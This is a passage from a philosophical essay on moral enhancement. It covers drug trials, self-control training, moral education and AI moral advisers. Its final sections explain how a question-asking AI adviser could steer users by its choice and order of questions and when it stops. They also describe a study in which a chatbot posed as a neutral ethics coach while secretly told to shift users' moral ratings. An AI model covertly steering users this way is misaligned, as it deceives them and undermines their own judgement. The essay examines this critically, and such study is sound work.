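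Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025) then compared the drug with a placebo in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*. They recruited 630 men in New South Wales who had at least two convictions for violence and scored high on a questionnaire about impulsiveness. All the men took sertraline for four weeks. Then 319 continued and 311 switched to a placebo, without knowing which they had. Over the next year, 22.6% of the sertraline group and 22.5% of the placebo group committed a violent offence that led to a conviction. Impulsiveness scores had started at around 85. Among the men who answered the questionnaire again, fewer than half of the total, scores fell by about 18 points on sertraline, which would have looked like a large benefit if they had not also fallen by about 19 on the placebo.

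Only about a quarter of the men were still taking their tablets after a year, so the trial doesn't prove that sertraline is useless. Over two years, 28.2% of the sertraline group committed a domestic violence offence, compared with 35.7% of the placebo group, which suggests a possible effect. But the researchers added the two-year analysis afterwards, and the difference at one year was not statistically significant. The result justifies another trial, but it isn't enough reason to start prescribing sertraline.

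Both groups also had weekly phone calls, monthly visits from nurses and a crisis line. In *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation*, Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared the men on the placebo with men who had dropped out before the groups were assigned. After adjustment for earlier offences and mental health, the placebo group committed about one fewer violent offence a year for every five men. Regular contact with people who took an interest in them may have reduced the men's violence when the drug could not. But men who keep their appointments probably differ from men who drop out in ways that are hard to adjust for.

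Drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) look more promising, at least in data from national registers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries*, followed 148,581 people in Sweden after a new diagnosis. Among those aged 15 or over, people who started medication within three months had a 13% lower rate of first convictions over the next two years than people who didn't. When the researchers counted repeat convictions too, the rate was 25% lower. They adjusted for many differences between the groups, but patients and doctors chose who got medication, so some differences may remain.

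One way round this is to compare the same people on and off medication, as Li, Coghill and colleagues (2025) did in *Increased Prescribing of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medication and Real-World Outcomes Over Time*. Conviction rates were 27% lower on medication in 2006–2010, and 16% lower in 2016–2020, when doctors were prescribing it to far more people. Much of the difference between the two periods disappeared when the researchers matched later patients to earlier ones by age and sex. The method removes the influence of genes and upbringing, but not of changes in a person's life, such as a new partner who gets him both to take his tablets and to stay at home.

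The results from prisons are less encouraging. In *Randomised controlled trial of the short-term effects of osmotic-release oral system methylphenidate*, Asherson, Johansson and colleagues (2023) gave 200 young male prisoners with ADHD either a common ADHD drug or a placebo for eight weeks. Symptoms improved in 48.3% of the drug group and 47.9% of the placebo group, and the prisoners' behaviour was no better on the drug. However, the drug group took less than half of their prescribed doses. *A Remedy for Crime?*, a review of such treatment in prisoners, found only one study that reported on reoffending, and it had 25 participants.

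Tom doesn't have ADHD, so he might prefer to practise self-control. Psychologists used to think willpower was like a muscle, which tires with use and grows stronger with exercise. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, re-examined the evidence that it tires. An earlier analysis had found a medium-sized effect, but small studies tend to be published only when they find an effect. After correcting for this, Carter and McCullough could not distinguish the effect from zero.

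The exercises have had similar trouble. In *How reliable are the effects of self-control training?*, Lee and Kemmelmeier (2017) asked people to use their non-dominant hand more often for two weeks. The participants' self-control didn't improve on a physical test, a mental test or by their own assessment. One study isn't conclusive, but there is little other evidence. According to *Training Willpower*, four meta-analyses of such training in young adults cover 33 studies, 11 of them unpublished.

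### Control or obedience?

Even the successful studies don't quite show that people became better at acting on their own judgement. Convictions depend on whether people obey the law and whether they get caught. If a man hits his partner and despises himself for it, fewer convictions probably mean he has more control. If he thinks he should punch anyone who insults him, they may mean he has started acting against his judgement. Huck broke the law by helping Jim, so a trial measuring offences would have counted his moment of weakness as a failure of the treatment.

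The best evidence that ADHD drugs improve control rather than obedience comes from a Norwegian study of 5,624 patients aged 10 to 18, *Effect of Pharmacological Treatment of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder on Criminality* (Widding-Havnerås, Zachrisson and colleagues, 2023). Some clinics prescribed medication more readily than others, so the researchers could estimate its effect on patients whose treatment depended on the clinic's preference. For every 14 such patients treated, one fewer faced a charge related to violence, and for every eight treated, one fewer faced a charge related to public disorder. The study found no evidence of an effect on drug, traffic, sexual or property charges.

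The researchers conclude that medication reduces impulsive crimes but not crimes that require planning. A drug that made people obedient should have reduced both. They also detected no increase in planned crime, which a reader of Kant might fear, but police charges would not include people who were calm enough to avoid getting caught.

Tests of self-control have the opposite problem. In the Stroop test, people see a word such as "red" and must name the colour of its ink while ignoring the word. This requires control but no moral judgement. Asherson and colleagues asked prisoners about their attitudes to violence, but only to see whether the drug improved those attitudes. They did not check whether each prisoner acted in line with his own views.

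Darby and Pascual-Leone review some brain-stimulation experiments that measured both judgement and conduct. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Stimulation over the right prefrontal cortex made people accept more unfair offers without changing how fair they judged the offers to be. In another experiment, stimulation made people punish offenders more lightly, though they considered them just as blameworthy as before.

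So an intervention can change what people do while leaving at least some of their judgements unchanged, as a neutral improvement in control would have to. But it's unclear whether these participants gained or lost control. Someone who accepts an unfair offer may be giving in to greed or resisting a spiteful urge to punish the other player at their own expense. A good trial would ask people beforehand what they think they ought to do and then count how often they do it.

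### The same pill in two towns

If such a pill existed, it could come closer to neutrality of effect than training in empathy or logic, because it needn't change anybody's mind. But it would change whose opinions made a difference. In the town of 1,000 adults, 600 agree with Anna that they owe strangers nothing. Suppose the other 400 agree with Tom that they owe a tenth of their income, and that everyone earns the same. Tom's side gives only 2% because of the restaurants, and Anna's side gives 0.5% because charity collectors embarrass them. Together they give the equivalent of 11 people's incomes. If everyone took the pill and acted exactly on their beliefs, Tom's side would give 40 incomes and Anna's side nothing.

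In a second town, 950 people agree with Anna and 50 with Tom. Together they give 5.75 incomes before the pill and 5 after it. The pill nearly quadruples giving in the first town and cuts it by 13% in the second, though nobody in either has changed their view of what they owe. An enhancer who knew nothing about local opinion could offer the pill in both towns with a clear conscience. One who wanted more money for famine relief would offer it only in the first town, and one who wanted less would offer it only in the second.

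Beliefs may also change over time. People who keep failing to live up to a demanding principle sometimes give it up, so the pill might help Tom's side keep theirs. Others learn something from their lapses. If Anna keeps giving money to the collector at her door, she may eventually ask herself whether she is only embarrassed or partly agrees with him. With perfect self-control, she would politely send him away and might never ask herself this.

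## Deciding which capacities to improve, and how much

Suppose the town council that paid for a course in logic now has money for a hundred hours of lessons, and that training in attention, empathy, reasoning and self-control has proved as neutral as anyone could hope. The council would still have to decide which abilities to teach, how far to develop each one, and how to divide the hours between them. Those choices could lead two towns to quite different morals, even if both councils taught only neutral abilities.

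### Two lists

People can disagree about which capacities to improve even when none of them mentions a moral conclusion. Suppose a retired headmistress on the council wants lessons in empathy, openness to new ideas and abstract reasoning. A churchwarden doesn't object to these, but would rather teach people to recognise when someone knows better than they do, to stand by their neighbours in hard times, and to learn from inherited customs.

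The headmistress's list and the churchwarden's differ mainly in which moral outlook they suit. Calling the first a list of capacities and the second a list of values would be misleading, because openness is a disposition in much the same way as loyalty is, and deferring to the right people takes skill, as choosing a surgeon does. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek (2009) found that American liberals rely mostly on care and fairness in their moral judgements, while conservatives also give a lot of weight to loyalty, authority and purity. If the council taught only the headmistress's abilities, it would mostly strengthen the ones liberals already use.

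Someone who can vividly imagine being a punished pupil, but has never practised seeing why a school needs discipline, will tend to side with the pupil. Openness makes people more willing to leave a church or a party when they have doubts, while loyalty keeps them there long enough for the doubts to pass or for them to reform it. Abstract reasoning probably counts most against inherited practices. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, thought that customs contain more wisdom than any one person could put into words. If he was right, people who learn to demand a reason for every custom will abandon some good ones because nobody can state the reason, though people who learn to trust custom will keep some bad ones if he was wrong.

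The council could teach only what both members want, such as a good memory, clear concepts and self-control. This shorter list would pass the test of whether an opponent would do the same. But it leaves out most of what either member thinks makes a good person, and the council would still have to decide how much of each ability people need.

### When more is worse

Brian Earp, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu argue in *Moral Neuroenhancement* that more of a capacity is not always better. Sharper hearing would be bad for someone trapped in a noisy place, and a soldier with traumatic memories may not want a better memory. Similarly, grief counsellors who cannot distance themselves from their clients' pain may become too exhausted to help them. How much empathy or righteous anger a person should have depends on their situation, their role and what they are already like, so a judge presumably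 needs less anger than a campaigner.

Earp, Douglas and Savulescu therefore extend their advice about controlling empathy to anger, disgust and the sense of fairness. They think improving people's ability to regulate such responses is more promising than strengthening the responses themselves. An enhancer who followed this advice wouldn't have to set one level of empathy for everyone.

But the ability to regulate a feeling includes both calling it up or quietening it at will and knowing when it is morally desirable. The first is a kind of self-control, about as neutral as other kinds and about as dangerous, since a torturer could use it to ignore a victim's screams. The second would stop the torturer, but it is just good moral judgement, and to train it, an enhancer needs some idea of when the feeling is desirable. So regulation solves the practical problem of how much empathy to give people,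 but not the problem of neutrality.

Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, worries more about the balance between capacities. He thinks drugs could safely correct a clear deficiency, such as a psychopath's lack of empathy, but that strengthening one capacity beyond the normal range is likely to worsen people's judgement. In one of his examples, a mother steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for her child's education. She is right that parents should give their children special consideration, but she gives this far too much weight relative to the idea that similar beings deserve similar treatment.

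Agar's warning also applies to reasoning and commitment. When an ordinary person follows an argument to the conclusion that they should let millions of people die, they usually feel that something has gone wrong and stop. A person with exceptional reasoning and commitment might carry on. Agar's examples include terrorists, and doctors who perform painful experiments on their own children. An enhancer who removed these emotional limits could favour utilitarian conclusions, because utilitarians need to override such feelings more often than most people do.

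Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, replies that a level above normal need not be excessive. Women score higher than men on empathy on average, so a drug could raise an average man's empathy to that of an average woman. It's hard to believe that this would make him dangerous. Drake also mentions Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who struggled not to cry aloud at the testimony of apartheid's victims and still recognised the dignity of white guards and officers.

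Drake also replies that the normal balance may be bad. A parent with $160,000 could send her daughter to MIT for four years, or send her to Penn State and save $40,000. At $14.21 per child, the savings would immunise 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against several dangerous diseases. Most people would see nothing wrong with choosing MIT, though the choice may do far more harm than stealing one dialysis machine.

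This shows that leaving the balance alone isn't neutral either, though it doesn't prove that the parent is wrong. Drake acknowledges that he is judging by harm and benefit, which a critic of consequentialism wouldn't accept. Agar needs some reason to think that normal people have the balance about right, and he can't rely only on their moral intuitions.

### Lowering self-interest

Ahlskog (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, tries to avoid choosing between concern for those close to us and concern for strangers. In Ahlskog's model, a person divides a limited resource, *G*, such as money, time or effort, among themselves, a narrow group of family and friends, and a wide group that includes strangers and society at large. The shares depend on the strength of three motives: self-interest (*s*), narrow concern (*n*) and wide concern (*w*).

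A simple version gives each group a share proportional to the strength of the motive, so strangers receive *G* × *w* / (*s* + *n* + *w*). Suppose Anna has 100 free hours a month (*G* = 100), and her motives have strengths *s* = 6, *n* = 3 and *w* = 1. She has some goodwill towards strangers but doesn't think she owes them anything. The table shows how her hours change when an enhancer alters one thing at a time.

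| Change | Herself | Family and friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Narrow concern doubles | 46 | 46 | 8 |
| Wide concern doubles | 55 | 27 | 18 |
| Self-interest halves | 43 | 43 | 14 |
| Anna gains 20 hours | 72 | 36 | 12 |

When Anna cares more about her family, strangers lose, even though she cares about them as much as before. Her family likewise loses when she cares more about strangers. Of the changes considered, only lowering self-interest and raising cognitive capacity help both groups, so Ahlskog recommends those two, which would give people more mental energy for everyone.

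Halving Anna's self-interest also keeps the ratio between her family and strangers at three to one. Ahlskog's proposal is more neutral on this point than strengthening either kind of altruism, because people could accept it whether or not they believe that charity begins at home. But it takes a position on how much people owe to others compared with themselves, which is much of what Anna's case is about. Ahlskog counts an intervention as moral enhancement if it makes someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in one situation and no less likely in any other. By this definition, even a person who already gives away too much would count as improved if she gave away more. Ahlskog concedes that lower self-interest may not benefit the individual and could, at the extreme, mean self-sacrifice.

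It is also unclear whether anyone can lower self-interest without changing something else. Ahlskog suggests weakening the sense of self, and cites experiments in which people became more helpful after seeing grand natural scenery. In others, people who had practised mindfulness were more likely to give up their chair to an actor who needed it. In other studies, people given psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, became more altruistic. These results are consistent with the model, but as Ahlskog says of mindfulness, they might have another explanation, and someone who feels at one with the universe may also start to care about different people.

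Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that cognitive and moral improvement are not separable aims, although raising cognitive capacity seems the safer recommendation because everyone can use more mental energy. They oppose Persson and Savulescu's proposal to hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement can accompany it. They imagine Derek, who spends nearly all his time memorising baseball statistics. His relationships suffer, and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. Derek knows many facts, but his mind is not flourishing, because he lacks wisdom. Wisdom seems to be a moral good as well as an intellectual one, since most philosophers who write about it think that a wicked person cannot be wise.

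Persson and Savulescu want people to feel properly grateful, angry and forgiving, but these emotions involve judgements. Being grateful to someone partly means thinking that they have done you a favour. So improving a person's gratitude also requires improving some of their thinking.

Carter and Gordon don't claim that every cognitive improvement makes people morally better, and a drug that helped Derek remember more statistics wouldn't. But their argument is awkward for an enhancer who hopes to stay neutral by improving only people's thinking. An enhancer with a narrow idea of good thinking may produce more people like Derek, while one who counts wisdom as part of good thinking needs a view about how to live well. Carter and Gordon suggest dropping the labels and asking about the likely effects of each enhancement, including whether people would treat each other better. This is sensible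 advice, but it means judging enhancements by their moral results, which Schaefer wants indirect enhancers to avoid.

### Kohlberg's stages

Schools have had to make these choices for much longer than bioethicists have. Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist at Harvard, tried to avoid them. He dismissed traditional character education as a "bag of virtues", because whoever runs the school chooses the virtues. He wanted schools to help children progress through stages of moral reasoning rather than indoctrinate them, and he believed that people everywhere go through these stages in the same order. At the lowest stages, children think about punishment and what they can get in return. Later they care about the approval of people close to them, and then about law and social order. At the highest stages, which many adults never reach, people ask whether the law respects principles that everyone could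 accept.

In a typical lesson, the teacher presents a dilemma. In the most famous one, Heinz's wife will die without a drug he cannot afford, and the class argues about whether he should steal it. The teacher presses for reasons, and pupils hear arguments slightly more advanced than their own. A pupil's stage of moral reasoning depends on their reasons rather than their verdict, so two pupils who disagree about Heinz can be at the same high stage. This looks very much like improving a capacity while leaving the conclusion open.

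These discussions raise scores. In an early trial by Blatt and Kohlberg (1975), more than half of a small Sunday school class moved up a stage in twelve weeks. Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985) reviewed 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test, in which people rate and rank the considerations that bear on six dilemmas. The main score is the share of a person's top-ranked considerations that are "postconventional", meaning that they come from the highest stages. Scores rose by about 0.4 standard deviations after programmes of dilemma discussion, compared with about 0.1 after ordinary courses in the humanities and social studies. The stages also seem to come in roughly the order that Kohlberg expected. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 test records, found that the data fit this order well.

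So the lessons moved pupils in the intended direction. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, doubted that moving in this direction was simply an improvement. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she pointed out that Kohlberg had built his stages on a study of boys, and argued that the stages favoured abstract justice over care for particular people. She describes two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake says that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy worries that Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife with nobody to look after her, so she wants him to talk to the chemist or borrow the money. Jake scores higher on Kohlberg's scale, but Amy has noticed things about the situation that he has missed.

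Later reviews found little difference between the scores of men and women with similar education, so Gilligan was probably wrong to think that the scale consistently marked women down. But her objection doesn't depend on this, because a man who reasons like Amy would also get a low score. Gilligan also described women who thought that being good meant always putting others first, and who had to learn that their own needs counted. Ahlskog's recommendation to lower self-interest would have been bad advice for them.

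In a more damaging experiment, Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) had left-wing, moderate and right-wing students take the Defining Issues Test twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a conservative or a radical would answer. The right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as radicals. They are unlikely to have become better at moral reasoning between the two tests. Apparently they could recognise the high-scoring answers all along but preferred others. Emler and colleagues concluded that "moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing". If so, a teacher who raises pupils' scores on the test is also moving their politics to the left.

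Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) defend the test in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*. They compared 46 members of a liberal church with 50 members of a conservative one in the same neighbourhood of Minneapolis–Saint Paul, and asked for their opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and the role of religion in schools. Test scores, political identity and religious beliefs together predicted these opinions better than any one of them alone, with a multiple correlation of 0.79. The test scores should have added little to the prediction if moral reasoning were only politics.

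Even so, Narvaez and colleagues report 37 significant associations between test scores and liberal attitudes, most with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6. They think this is because people who reach the later stages hold authority to account instead of supporting it unquestioningly, and support established practices only when they serve the community's shared ideals. This explanation would not reassure the churchwarden, who might say that a practice can deserve support because it is established. Narvaez and colleagues answer that the highest level, as they define it, has room for both liberals and communitarian critics of liberalism. But those critics are philosophers who defend tradition with arguments, which is different from trusting it.

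Other research suggests a weaker link with politics. *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, a later meta-analysis, found that moral reasoning had an average correlation of only −0.07 with political orientation in 14 studies with 12,814 people, compared with 0.24 with academic ability. The earlier figures came only from statistically significant results, which may explain part of the difference. Lapsley, Harwell and colleagues found in *Moral judgment, personality, and attitude to authority in early and late adolescence* that moral reasoning was unrelated to attitudes towards particular authorities such as parents and the police.

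Emler and colleagues therefore probably went too far in saying that the test measures only politics. But the scale isn't neutral, despite the weak correlation, because it ranks reasons that appeal to law and established order below reasons that appeal to general principles. Kohlberg gave up on neutrality after several years working with a democratic school in Massachusetts. He wrote in 1978 that moral education had to include some indoctrination, and that teachers had to stand up for particular values as well as guide discussion.

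### Children who inherit their values

Values clarification, another method popular in American schools at the time, tried not to use a scale. In *Values and Teaching* (1966), Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon recommended that teachers ask pupils what they prize, whether they chose it freely after considering the alternatives, and whether they act on it. The teacher was not supposed to say whether the answer was right. In one of the book's sample lessons, a pupil asks whether this means the class can decide whether to be honest in tests. The teacher replies that pupils may choose their own values but will have to be honest in tests anyway.

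So the method was neutral about moral conclusions until one affected the running of the school, but it always took a position on how people should acquire their values. By its criteria, keeping the Sabbath isn't yet a value for a girl who does it because her family always has and who has never considered doing anything else. The method may not have achieved much, since Alan Lockwood's 1978 review of the research found little convincing evidence that it changed pupils' values.

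Liberal philosophers disagree about how far the state may go in teaching children to examine the way of life they inherit. Rawls thought that free and equal citizens have two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which they need to cooperate on fair terms. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes life worth living. But Rawls didn't want schools to teach that a self-chosen life is the best kind, because many religious citizens reasonably disagree. He thought schools should teach children their rights, including the fact that leaving one's religion isn't a crime, and prepare them to support themselves and cooperate with others. He accepted, with some regret, that even this might draw some of them away from their parents' way of life.

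Amy Gutmann, a political philosopher, doubts that schools can separate education for citizenship from education for autonomy. Citizens have to compare political views and understand people who live differently. A child who learns to compare political parties can also compare churches. This seems right, and it means a state with good neutral reasons for teaching civic skills will still weaken some traditional communities more than others.

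The best-known legal case is *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), in which fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee objected to a school reading series. The stories covered many religions and ways of life, and the parents didn't want their children to keep reading them without hearing that their own faith was the true one. One mother, Vicki Frost, also objected to exercises that encouraged children to use their imagination beyond the limits of scripture. A federal appeals court ruled against the parents because the school hadn't required any child to affirm or deny a belief.

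The court in effect relied on the distinction between capacities and conclusions. But the parents were objecting to a capacity. They thought it was wrong for children to get into the habit of imagining other ways of life sympathetically, so telling them that the children could draw their own conclusions didn't help. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), by contrast, the US Supreme Court sided with a different group of parents, in Maryland, who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The majority thought the books went beyond exposure and presented particular values as ones to celebrate, while the dissenting justices saw the lessons as exposure to different people and ideas. Judges who accept the distinction can evidently still disagree about how to apply it to a picture book.

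William Galston, another political philosopher, argues that a liberal state should mainly protect people's freedom to live differently, including the freedom not to examine their lives. The usual answer is that a child who has read about other faiths can still choose her parents' faith, while a child who has never heard of other faiths cannot choose one of them. This is a good reason to prefer the reading books. But the first child can no longer hold her parents' faith the way they do, as the only life she has ever considered.

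### How sharp is the line?

The choice of which capacities to improve can favor some moral views even when the enhancer isn't aiming at any particular conclusion. The headmistress may have no verdict in mind and include openness simply because she can't imagine a good person without it. This weakens the case for using the enhancer's aim to draw a sharp line between capacities and conclusions, as the aim was all that separated the two teachers who chose the same three exercises. Schaefer concedes that an indirect enhancer "cannot be completely substantively neutral", but replies that the enhancer has to take a position on only a few substantive questions. This is plausible for spotting contradictions, but much less so for weighing empathy against respect for authority.

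At the other extreme, someone might conclude that there is no real line between improving people's moral capacities and giving them moral conclusions. Sparrow, in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, argues that a society-wide programme of biological moral enhancement would necessarily commit the state to a controversial moral perfectionism, which is roughly a view about what sort of people citizens ought to be. Sparrow adds that if the state could reliably identify some people as more moral than others by nature, this would threaten the ideal of equality. Kohlberg's scale raised a milder version of this problem by implying that people who defended the established order were less mature than their critics. On this view, if every list of capacities contains an ideal of the good person, the council has no reason to give a hundred hours of lessons instead of installing the ideal directly.

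The trouble with this conclusion is that people can use what the lessons teach them against the council. A graduate of the headmistress's course might argue, more ably than before, that openness is overrated and that the town should have listened to the churchwarden. She would be much less likely to do this if the council had instead implanted a belief in openness and made it hard to shake. Both methods favour the headmistress's outlook, but the lessons also make people better able to reject it.

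It therefore seems best to treat the neutrality of a list as a matter of degree, judged by how many rival outlooks could use each ability for their own purposes and how easily people who have it could criticise the reasons for teaching it. Spotting contradictions does well on both counts. Understanding other people's points of view does nearly as well, despite Vicki Frost's objections. Openness makes criticism easier but is less useful to people who value steadfastness. Deference to custom suits fewer outlooks and usually makes criticism harder. Counting how many opinions the training changes is a less useful test, because lessons in logic might unsettle half of what a person believes, while implanting the belief that one must never jump a queue, which is plainly a conclusion, would leave almost every other moral opinion as it was.

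By this standard, the headmistress's list is more neutral than the churchwarden's. She should be a little suspicious of that result, because anyone who cares so much about criticism already values openness. The churchwarden has a reason to accept the standard only if he thinks the council or the customs he trusts might be wrong.

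## AI advisers that question instead of telling

The council could give each resident an AI adviser to consult about their own moral problems, instead of choosing one list of abilities for everybody. Philosophers have proposed several designs, which differ mainly in how much thinking they leave to the user.

### Verdicts, values and questions

The simplest adviser gives verdicts. Anna describes her salary, parents and savings, and the adviser applies whatever moral theory its designers built in and tells her she owes a tenth of her income. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) reports that the philosopher Eric Dietrich expects machines to become so much better at morality that we should let them multiply and eventually overtake us. An adviser that gives verdicts might be impartial and never get tired, but Anna would practise only following instructions. This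 is the plainest form of direct enhancement, because the program contains the conclusion before she starts typing.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would advise users according to their own values. Users could enter their values themselves, choose a ready-made set such as a Catholic or utilitarian one, or answer questions about particular cases, from which the software would infer their principles. The adviser would then gather the relevant facts and rank the user's options by how well they fit those principles. In effect, its advice would always be conditional, telling users what they ought to do if they hold those principles. For example, a shopper who cares about animals could find out which eggs to buy without researching the farms herself.

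This would help people live up to their own standards, but it wouldn't make them better at applying those standards, because the adviser would do that for them. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* adds that users would be even less likely to reconsider their values once a supposedly reliable computer gave advice based on them. Giubilini and Savulescu are more hopeful, because the advice will sometimes shock users. A utilitarian who learns that she ought to give away most of her income might accept this, settle for giving a third, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much. But this only works for principles with unwelcome implications, and Anna's principle that she owes strangers nothing would mostly produce advice she likes.

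Designers can still influence the conclusions. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to install "moral filters" that prevent the adviser from recommending, for example, killing or stealing. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* objects that deciding what to filter out already means taking a moral position. Few people would mind a ban on recommending murder, but a more serious worry is that somebody has to turn a vague value into an instruction. If Anna enters "fairness", the adviser could take this to mean that people should keep what they earn, or that nobody should starve while others throw food away.

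Language models seem to do worse at this step than at the ones that follow it. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* describes a test in which 18 open models turned abstract values such as loyalty into rules for particular situations, and judged whether actions complied with such rules. When the best model wrote out its reasoning, an automatic grader accepted 80% of its rules and 98% of its judgments. The grader agreed with human judges only about three quarters of the time, and models have improved a lot since that test in 2025. Still, the difference makes sense, because people who share a value often disagree about what it requires.

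*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes an adviser that asks questions instead of giving verdicts. The user says what she thinks, and the adviser asks her why. It asks what she means by words such as "owe", tells her when a factual claim lacks evidence, and points out when two of her beliefs contradict each other. She defends or revises her view, and the questions continue. The adviser also warns her about biases and, once she has decided, suggests how to carry out her decision. Lara and Deckers hope that she would eventually learn to question herself without the machine.

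*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* adds virtual reality to the design, to let users experience a situation from somebody else's position, and sensors to warn them when they are too tired or hungry to decide well. The adviser would have no face and wouldn't imitate the user's emotions, because people who become attached to a machine are easier to manipulate. Together, these functions exercise reasoning, conceptual understanding and perspective-taking, which are close to the capacities on Schaefer and Savulescu's list. The article describes the adviser as neutral, but also accepts that anyone who met its standards of consistency and evidence would have to reject many widely accepted moral positions, so its effects would not be neutral even though its aim is.

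### How questions can steer

Even an adviser that only asks questions can lead people to a conclusion. Suppose Anna tells a Socratic adviser that she owes distant strangers nothing. If its maker wants her to give, it can ask whether she would be obliged to pull a drowning toddler out of a paddling pool. If its maker wants her to keep her money, it can ask whether she owes a kidney to a stranger who needs one. Both questions are fair, but the first challenges her view and the second supports it.

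The order of the questions matters too. If the adviser brings up famine just after the paddling pool, Anna will probably think of famine relief as another rescue. If it has just asked how much her parents rely on her, she may think of relief as taking money away from them. The adviser also has to choose examples. To illustrate what aid does, it could describe a child saved by a cheap vaccine or a village pump that broke after a year, and both stories could be true.

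An adviser that only asks questions can still influence a person's conclusion by choosing when to stop, which is easy to overlook. Suppose Anna is so torn that after each round of questions she is equally likely to think she owes something or nothing, regardless of what she thought before. If the adviser always stops after four rounds, she will end up thinking she owes something half the time. If it stops as soon as she says she owes something, and otherwise after four rounds, she will end up thinking so 15 times out of 16, even if every question is perfectly balanced. Real people are less changeable, but conversations about ethics rarely reach a natural end, so the choice of when to stop still matters. Letting Anna decide would help, though she might stop as soon as she found an excuse to keep her money.

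### Pointing at the window

Landes and colleagues explain why questions might still be better than verdicts. Suppose Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk, and Rahij notices it is raining. He could tell Sonja, but then her belief would depend on his reliability, or he could point at the window and let her see for herself. Landes and colleagues call advisers that tell people what to do "authority machines" and advisers that help people see for themselves "inspiration machines".

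They prefer inspiration machines partly because a verdict without its reasons, like a belief implanted in Anna, is little help in new cases. If an authority machine stops working, someone who relied on it will also be no better off than before, and may be worse off for lack of practice. Richter cites a similar point by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to use it to become more intelligent.

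Phrasing everything as a question isn't enough. If an adviser asks Anna whether she is *sure* she wants the steak when there is a vegan pizza on the menu, she will hear a verdict. If it instead tells her that steak is the right choice because it will give her the most pleasure, she might recognise this as her own reason and find it rather weak. Landes and colleagues think what matters is whether users treat the adviser's words as something to think about. People will ignore an adviser if they believe it is guessing, and may simply obey it if they believe it is an expert, as a superintelligence would probably seem to be.

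Landes and colleagues also think that people can learn from an inspiration machine without worrying about its intentions. In one of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper, and she realises that she really has. Their claim is true of a single remark, because Sonja can check it, but less true of a long series of remarks. If Rahij dislikes walks and points at the window only when it is raining, Sonja will see real rain every time but end up thinking that the local weather is worse than it is.

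### Language models in these roles

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, compared four kinds of adviser using five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They instructed each model to act as a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor or a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other three approaches. In each role, the models responded to six dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud at work, over three scripted turns. The researchers scored the 360 replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities.

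The Socratic questioner scored highest on supporting the user's autonomy and on staying neutral, but it was weak at recognising emotions. It had the highest average score, 5.95, compared with 5.64 for the virtue exemplar. Wu and colleagues still ranked the virtue exemplar first because they multiplied each average by a measure of how even the six scores were. People who mainly want an adviser to leave conclusions open have no obvious reason to accept that formula.

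No real users took part, which is a more basic problem. Replies scored higher on the scales if they sounded respectful of autonomy, for example by telling the user that the choice was theirs alone. An adviser could say this in every reply and still choose its questions to favour one answer.

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) asked 217 students whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. The students discussed this for ten minutes in groups of three. In some groups, one member was secretly a supportive or contrarian GPT-5 agent, and most of the students didn't notice that it was an AI.

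Students in groups with a supportive AI gave reasons or qualifications with 86% of their claims, compared with 76% in groups without an AI and 77% in groups with a contrarian one. But their final choices depended mainly on their initial views, not on the kind of group they were in. This is roughly what someone who favours improving moral capacities would hope for, since the students argued better without moving towards a particular answer. However, arguing better for ten minutes may not have made anyone a better reasoner the next day. The researchers also hadn't told either kind of AI to promote a particular verdict, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an adviser promotes one.

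### A neutral coach with a hidden goal

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot this kind of goal. They described it in its instructions as an ethics coach "with neutral position", but also told it to influence the user's moral ratings without revealing the direction.

The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, each read eight short cases, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the cases with the coach, for five minutes each. After the other four, they talked to a similar chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. After each conversation they rated the case again, and 47 of them rated the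 cases a third time about two weeks later.

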